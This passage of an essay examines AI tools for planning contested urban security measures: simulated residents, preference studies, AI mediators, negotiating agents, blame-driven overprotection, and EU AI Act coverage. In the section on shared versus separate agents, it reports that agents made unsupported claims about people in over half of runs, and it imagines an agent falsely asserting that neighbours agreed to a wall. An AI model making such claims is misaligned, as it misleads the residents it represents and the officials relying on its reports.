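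In the Huilongguan district, the final plan scored 0.787 on "satisfaction", compared with 0.708 for the best competing method. The researchers calculated this score by asking each simulated resident which facilities it most needed, then checking how many were within 500 metres of its home. Discussion raised the score, but a language model wrote both the needs and the discussion, so the result shows only that the plan met the needs the model had invented. The score measures distance in a straight line and, like Intelli-Planner's satisfaction ratings, leaves out how a wall affects people.

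A companion paper, *Large language model empowered participatory urban planning* (Zhou, Lin and Li, 2024), states that the aim is not to replace real people and that how faithfully the software can imitate them remains an open question.

*LiPUP-MA* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more promising approach. In it, 300 simulated residents spend a day in the planned district, going to work, shops and parks. After each trip they comment on the journey and the places at either end, and a planning agent uses the comments to change the plan. After three cycles in a Berlin district, the average trip fell from 652 to 564 metres, and satisfaction rose from 2.57 to 3.12 out of 5. In a Beijing district, satisfaction rose only from 2.57 to 2.69.

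This system measures access to services along the road network, so a wall that forced a detour could lower the score. The simulated residents could also complain about the wall. When the researchers attached the same comments to the wrong places, the revised plan got worse, which suggests that the planning agent was using the place-specific information in the comments.

The check against human judgment was much weaker. Three members of the research team read the experiences of 50 simulated residents and rated each resident's satisfaction. The software agreed with them in 86% of cases, so it can judge a simulated day much as a person would. But Ni and colleagues did not ask anyone living in either district whether the simulated days resembled their own.

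The best evidence for simulating residents comes from Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave every transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The model matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own two weeks later. When it had only demographic details, the figure was about 71%. The planning studies rely on similarly thin profiles. Simulated residents may still be useful for finding objections that planners have missed, but a city shouldn't treat their votes as public support until it has used them to predict some real votes and checked how accurate the predictions were, including for minorities.

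### What people in Montréal preferred

Rashid Mushkani, a planning researcher in Montréal, has worked with real residents instead. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) spent two years working with 30 community organisations to find out what people wanted from public spaces. Participants named 634 qualities and reduced them to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. They then compared pairs of AI-generated images of streets and squares on three of the criteria at a time, using a slider with a neutral midpoint.

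This produced 37,710 usable comparisons, enough to train an image generator. But only 18 people made them, averaging about 2,100 each, and a group that small can't represent Montréal.

The researchers trained an image generator on most of these comparisons, and 25 people later compared its images with those of the original version. Of the 2,100 judgments reported in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), 700 favoured the trained version, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. The trained version won 70% of the judgments that expressed a preference, but only a third of the total. A seller could truthfully advertise the 70%, but the one-third figure gives a much better idea of how much the training achieved.

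A neutral answer can mean that two designs are equally good, or that the picture doesn't show what the person needs to know, such as whether the guards in a square will be polite. Neutral answers were more common when the pictures looked alike or the written description was vague, and more common for inclusivity and diversity than for comfort. Mushkani treats a high share of neutral answers as a warning that the city needs to ask in another way.

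The training method discarded the neutral answers and reduced the three ratings in each comparison to a single winner by majority vote. If a design with a barrier looked safer but less comfortable and less inviting, the software learned only that the other design was better. The training data therefore already included some weighting of safety against other qualities before any planner had chosen one.

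"Safety" also had more than one meaning. The participants' definition included freedom from crime, hazards and harassment, and it listed protective barriers alongside good lighting and other people nearby. When users asked for a safe place, the generator sometimes added police, whose presence may reassure one resident but drive away another who expects to be stopped.

A related Montréal project, Street Review, had people rate photographs of real streets, first alone and then in groups. Discussion led some of them to notice different details or interpret a criterion differently. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) reports that the discussion brought people closer together on some criteria without ending the disagreement. A poll and a discussion can therefore give a city different answers from the same people, even when both are fair.

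The project then trained a model to predict how six groups of residents would rate a street, and applied it to 45,000 images. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in ratings of images it hadn't seen. But the ratings came from only 12 people, so the score for any one group may depend on just a few of them. A citywide map of older women's views, for example, could reflect the opinions of only two or three participants.

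### AI mediators

AI can also help real people find something they agree on. In 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with the Habermas Machine, which they named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question.
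2. A language model drafts many statements that the group might accept, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts and criticise the winner.
5. The software writes new versions in response to the criticism, and the members vote again.

This system uses software to predict people's votes, but only to select drafts, which those people then accept or criticise. It uses rankings partly because if people could state how strong their preferences were, they would have a reason to exaggerate.

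More than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That lead is modest, but the machine took seconds rather than the minutes mediators needed. Groups were also less divided after the process. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, and the revised ones gave minorities somewhat more weight. The extra weight could help the people who would lose most from a wall, if they take part.

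A statement can win wide agreement by being vague. Nearly everyone could accept that the square should be "safe and welcoming", but the council couldn't use that to decide how wide to make the gate. The machine would be more useful to a city if it drafted a statement on a particular plan, including the costs and delays. The philosophical objection is that consensus may be the wrong goal for discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not want discussion steered towards consensus. People may need to find out exactly where they disagree, and a well-written compromise can hide that.

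Mediation also takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. The paper explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This would help people who work in the evenings or care for children. But it brings back the problem with simulated residents, because a representative may misstate what its user wants and the user may never notice.

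### One agent each, or one for everybody

If residents send agents, a city could let each person's agent negotiate with the others or have one shared agent gather everyone's preferences. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared these arrangements in 77 scenarios. In each, people with different wishes had to share something limited, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order, though none of the scenarios involved city planning.

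The shared agent usually did better than separate agents. When researchers' agents had to divide a computing budget, separate agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while one shared agent achieved 64%. In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as separate agents did.

Some of the causes would matter in a planning dispute. As teams working on the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with one model and from 82% to 25% with another. In the group bookings, the agent that placed the final order had nearly always been sent the special request, but often completed the order before the message arrived. Another model checked the transcripts and flagged unsupported claims about people by separate agents in more than half of the runs with Claude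 models. In a negotiation over the square, an agent might claim without evidence that the people on the next street had already agreed to the wall.

Better rules often closed the gap. With clearer instructions, separate agents at the clinic booked 95% of urgent patients in time and found new appointments for the patients they displaced, while the shared agent booked 84% without those instructions. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% from just rerunning them.

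These results don't show that a city should give everyone the same agent. In most of the scenarios, Paliskara and colleagues could calculate the best outcome or define success in advance, while people arguing over a wall disagree about what would count as success. A shared agent needs instructions on how to weigh residents' preferences against each other, and whoever writes those instructions gains a great deal of power. Separate agents would at least argue each resident's case. A city could combine the two by having a shared agent propose a plan and letting each resident's own agent object to it. Every objection would go to the council in the resident's own words.

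## Rules for an AI planner when people disagree

Once the objections reach the council, the officials who decide have a reason to choose too much protection, because they may later have to defend their decision. If an attacker kills people at an unprotected market, everyone will soon know who turned down the barriers, but if the city builds a wall it didn't need, nothing may ever reveal the mistake. Software that learns from these officials' decisions may also choose too much protection.

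### Blame

The most direct evidence comes from *A policy maker's dilemma* (2011), in which McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther asked people about spending against terrorism before an imagined attack and about blame after one. Blame depended on how severe and upsetting the attack was and hardly at all on how likely it had been. Pointing out the likelihood changed people's spending priorities but not whom they blamed. After an attack, an official who had sensibly left a market with a 1 in 15,000 risk unprotected could expect about as much blame as one who had ignored a serious threat.

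The study did not measure blame for needless protection, the other half of the asymmetry. People do complain when a few of them lose a lot of freedom, as when residents sued over the gates at Whitley Heights. A two-minute delay for each of 500,000 visitors is much less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

Voters' behaviour is harder to interpret. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparation, although a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. If voters treat terrorism the same way, officials may buy too little protection before an attack and too much after it. Support for the government can rise or fall after an attack. George W. Bush's approval rating rose from 51% to 90% after 9/11, while Spain's governing party lost an election three days after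 the Madrid train bombings of 2004.

Software could learn the bias from an official's decisions. When lost time is counted, the seasonal barriers (Plan B) are justified if the yearly chance of an attack is above 1.4%. If an official ignores the lost time and treats an attack as twice as bad as it is because she would be blamed for it, she will approve the barriers whenever the chance is above 0.5%. Software trained to reproduce her decisions would learn the lower threshold, with no information that it partly reflects concern for her career.

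An AI planner can also add to the pressure on officials to choose protection. An official who rejects its recommendation to build a wall leaves a written warning on file for investigators to find after an attack, while one who accepts can say the software recommended it. A city can reduce this problem by openly setting the weights given to protection and freedom, instead of having the planner learn them from past approvals, and by recording the expected loss of freedom in the same file as the expected loss of life. Past decisions are still worth studying because they may reflect local knowledge that no formula contains.

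### Rights the software can't trade away

A city can make certain freedoms hard constraints. Robert Nozick defended rights of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), calling them side constraints. For the square, the city might forbid guards from singling people out by ethnicity and require that nobody's walk to a school or clinic grow by more than five minutes.

But rights conflict, and visitors to the market have a right to life. Nozick left open whether constraints should hold when the alternative is a catastrophe. European human rights law allows no exceptions to the ban on torture, but lets states restrict freedom of movement when public safety requires it. Software that enforced the five-minute limit without exception would reject a plan to seal off a street for an hour around a suspicious lorry. The city could let a named official suspend the limit for a few days and publish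 the reason.

The limit also gives designers a reason to aim just below it. The permanent wall (Plan C) adds six minutes to each crossing, but a designer could pass by moving one gate to cut the detour to 4 minutes 59 seconds. Constraints work better for acts that a city wants to rule out entirely, such as ethnic profiling, than for losses that grow gradually.

### Showing several plans

An AI planner can remove any plan that is worse than another in every respect and present the rest without choosing a winner. Suppose an agent proposes leaving concrete blocks around the square all year, a plan that scores 0.70 on security, 0.90 on mobility, 0.80 on festivity and 0.90 on contact. The seasonal barriers score higher on all four, so the planner can drop the blocks without knowing how much weight anyone gives each measure. The open square, the barriers and the wall all remain, because each is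 best at something or offers a compromise that the others don't. Economists call such plans Pareto-efficient.

This test removes fewer plans as a city measures more qualities. If a planner generated 1,000 plans with random, unrelated scores, about 7 would remain with two qualities, 76 with four and 537 with eight. No council will read 537 plans, so somebody has to choose which ones it sees.

The choice of plans for the short list can decide the outcome. Experiments on consumer choice have found that people often favour an option when it sits between two extremes, so a planner that adds a fortress to the list could make a wall look moderate. The city should set the rule for the short list in advance, for example by asking for the best plan at each of five levels of spending, and let any councillor request a plan that the rule left out.

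### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that people who make a choice they can't undo lose the chance to use what they learn later, a disadvantage that is easy to overlook. Their example was developing natural land, but the argument also applies to building a defensive wall.

Suppose a wall would last 30 years. It yields a net €2 million a year if the present threat persists and loses €2 million a year if the threat fades. The chance that it persists is 60%. Building now is worth:

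30 × (0.6 × €2 million − 0.4 × €2 million) = €12 million

The city could instead use removable barriers for a year, at no net gain, and build the wall only if the threat persists. That leaves 29 useful years:

0.6 × 29 × €2 million = €34.8 million

Waiting is worth €22.8 million more because the city avoids a 40% chance of being stuck with a harmful wall. With these figures, building immediately is better only if the threat is more than about 97% likely to persist. (None of the sums discount future years.)

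This assumes that a year reveals the answer. The table shows what happens if it doesn't.

| What the city does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Builds now | €12 million |
| Waits, and the year's evidence is always right | €34.8 million |
| Waits, and the evidence is right 80% of the time | €23.2 million |
| Waits, learns nothing and builds anyway | €11.6 million |

The city loses little by waiting, even if it learns nothing, but most of the value of waiting comes from what the city learns. It would learn very little from a year without an attack. If a persisting threat meant a 5% chance of an attack each year and a faded one meant no chance, a year without an attack would lower the probability that the threat persists only from 60% to 59%. The city would have to look for better evidence, such as whether police had broken up the group behind the threats.

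The result also depends on the wall being hard to remove. If the city could scrap it after a year for less than €1 million, including the wasted building work, building now would be slightly better than waiting. Scrapping a real wall would probably cost more than that, and politics may be a bigger obstacle than money. Even barriers that look removable may be hard to scrap, since Belfast's first peace wall was meant to be temporary. An AI planner should therefore ask who would have to approve a removal as well as whether it is physically possible.

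Preferring reversible measures can be dangerous when the only alternative to a permanent measure is no protection, because a death is irreversible too. In the example, removable barriers protect the square during the year of waiting. A city with a specific warning and no barriers in storage shouldn't spend a year learning before it acts.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date on security barriers forces a city to decide again whether to keep them. They come down after, say, three seasons unless the council votes to keep them, so the people who want them have to make the case.

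Emergency laws show how easily this can fail. In November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, Britain enacted the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which was to lapse after six months unless Parliament renewed it. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until the permanent Terrorism Act 2000 replaced it. In the United States, Congress set 16 sections of the Patriot Act, the country's main law in response to 9/11, to expire in 2005, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

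However, the National Security Agency had used one of the other two sections to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, which the public learned in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection when the section came up for renewal in 2015. The renewal deadline gave opponents a chance to stop the collection, but they could use it only because they knew what the agency had been doing.

A review of the barriers needs the same kind of information, so the city should count crossings, stalls and visitors before it installs anything. It should also set aside money for removal at the start and assign the review to someone other than the department that bought the barriers. Plan B costs about €0.7 million a year, including lost time, or €2.1 million for another three seasons. A €50,000 review would pay for itself if it had at least a 2.4% chance of leading the city to remove barriers that prevented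 nothing.

If a divided council fails to agree before the expiry date, the city can also lose protection that works. A single automatic extension of a few months would give the council another chance to agree without making the barriers permanent by default.

### Notice, appeal and a human decision

Residents can object to an AI planner only if they know about it. Helsinki and Amsterdam publish registers of the AI systems they use, and Vlasova and colleagues report that these registers show what data each system uses and how people oversee it. To object to a plan for a particular square, residents would also need to see the plan itself, the detours it is expected to cause, the weights used to score it and the rejected alternatives.

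Security officials may reasonably refuse to publish some of this, because a list of the barrier's weak points would help an attacker. But the length of a detour isn't secret, since anyone can time it. The city could publish the losses of freedom in full and let an independent reviewer with security clearance check the rest. If the secret part doesn't support the plan, the reviewer should be able to say so publicly.

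Appeals also favour people with free evenings and lawyers. A shopkeepers' association may get a gate moved, while night-shift workers who use the same route never learn about the hearing. And an appeal that suspends the plan can leave a crowd unprotected for months. A city could allow removable barriers while it hears an appeal but delay permanent construction until it decides, since winning an appeal does little good once a wall is built.

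The appeal should go to a person who can change the plan, but that person's approval alone is a weak safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight they require. A city can test its own officers by occasionally giving them a draft with a known fault, such as a missing wheelchair route, and counting how often they notice it. If they usually miss it, the city needs to give them more time, better information or fewer cases.

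### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places the heaviest duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems, who must document them, keep logs and arrange human oversight. These systems include safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, set new dates.

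| What applies | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on most live biometric identification by police in public places | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

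The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mainly bought time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

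Most planning advice will probably fall outside the high-risk category. Under the amended Act, a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that merely inform or optimise, and cover infrastructure only where a national government has formally identified the operator as critical. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists software that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not software that analyses traffic and only offers insights.

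A tool that scores barrier plans for a council looks much more like the second example. But the draft guidelines include "road network planning" among the services of a critical road authority, so a planner that worked for such an authority might be covered if its errors could directly endanger people. Under the same guidelines, a component designed solely to prevent damage by third parties isn't a safety component, which seems to exclude protection from attack. Yet the Commission's page lists cameras and radar that guard the perimeter of electricity infrastructure as high-risk. The guidelines were still a draft in September 2026 and predate the July amendment, so the final version may settle this.

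Even if a system counts as high-risk infrastructure, the Act gives residents little help when a plan restricts their freedom. It requires public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights, and it gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but both provisions exempt critical infrastructure. The Act also doesn't apply to PlanAssist in England, and Britain's 2025 Act regulates premises and events regardless of the software used to plan them.

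### Faces in the crowd

The rules on biometric identification are stricter. Police in the EU may not use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes as narrow. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the wording of one, which covers a terrorist attack if the threat is "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable". Germany's "abstractly high" threat to Christmas markets shouldn't be enough, because there is no sign of a specific plan and the exception would otherwise apply every winter.

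Police may search recorded footage for a particular suspect, but from December 2027 they will generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority within 48 hours of starting the search. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* give examples of searches that will never be allowed, such as scanning everyone in a square during a demonstration to see who was there.

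These limits apply to the use of biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or the way they walk. They don't cover software that follows someone by their red scarf or counts a crowd. Software that claims to infer hostile intentions from a person's walk would count as high-risk. An AI planner that proposes cameras should therefore state what the software will analyse, because identical cameras can have very different legal consequences depending on their software.

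### Mushkani's proposals for cities

Since the AI Act does not regulate most planning advice, cities that want firmer rules will have to write them. Mushkani drafts such rules in the Montréal thesis. Before buying a system, a city would write a charter stating the system's purpose, what it may not decide and which uses are forbidden. The contract would give the city access to the system's records and the right to pause it. Anyone who wanted to use a planning tool's output for punishment or enforcement would need separate permission.

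Residents could challenge the system at four levels. The examples from the market square are invented.

| Level | What a resident can ask for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A fix to inaccurate public information | The notice leaves out a detour |
| Output | A review of a particular result and its data | The pedestrian count missed wheelchair users |
| Use | A pause while someone checks for unapproved uses | Police use the barrier tool to plan searches |
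| Whole system | An audit, a new approval process or withdrawal | Plan after plan sends detours through the same district |

The city would also have to recommission the system, or approve it again, on a fixed schedule and after important developments such as a cluster of complaints, a shift in the local population or a change in the city's aims. Mushkani wants the street and the software that helped design it to go through this process together. When the city reviewed the barriers in the square, it would then also check whether the planner's predictions about queues and crossings had come true.

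A standing panel of 12 to 18 residents, chosen to reflect the city's diversity and paid for their time, would meet every three months. It would keep a log of disagreements so that minority objections stayed on record after a vote. The panel could block a project at the start if, for instance, the designers had reduced contested values to a single score without justification. Once the system was running, the panel could only recommend a pause, and a city office would decide. This is a weakness if that office would be blamed for an attack during the pause.

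Smaller cities may not have the staff for all this, so Mushkani scales the rules to the system's impact. Internal analysis would need little more than documentation and periodic review, while a system that shapes how the city spends money would need the full process. Systems close to law enforcement would need special authorisation and might be banned. An AI planner could move between these levels without a change to its software, for example if a council began to use its attack-risk map to decide where police stop people.

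Mushkani acknowledges that no city has yet taken the framework through a full cycle of purchase, use, complaints, updates and retirement. Mushkani also warns that a city could complete every form and hold every workshop without changing any decision. People could tell whether this was happening if the city published how many objections changed the plan, and how many pauses the panel requested and got.
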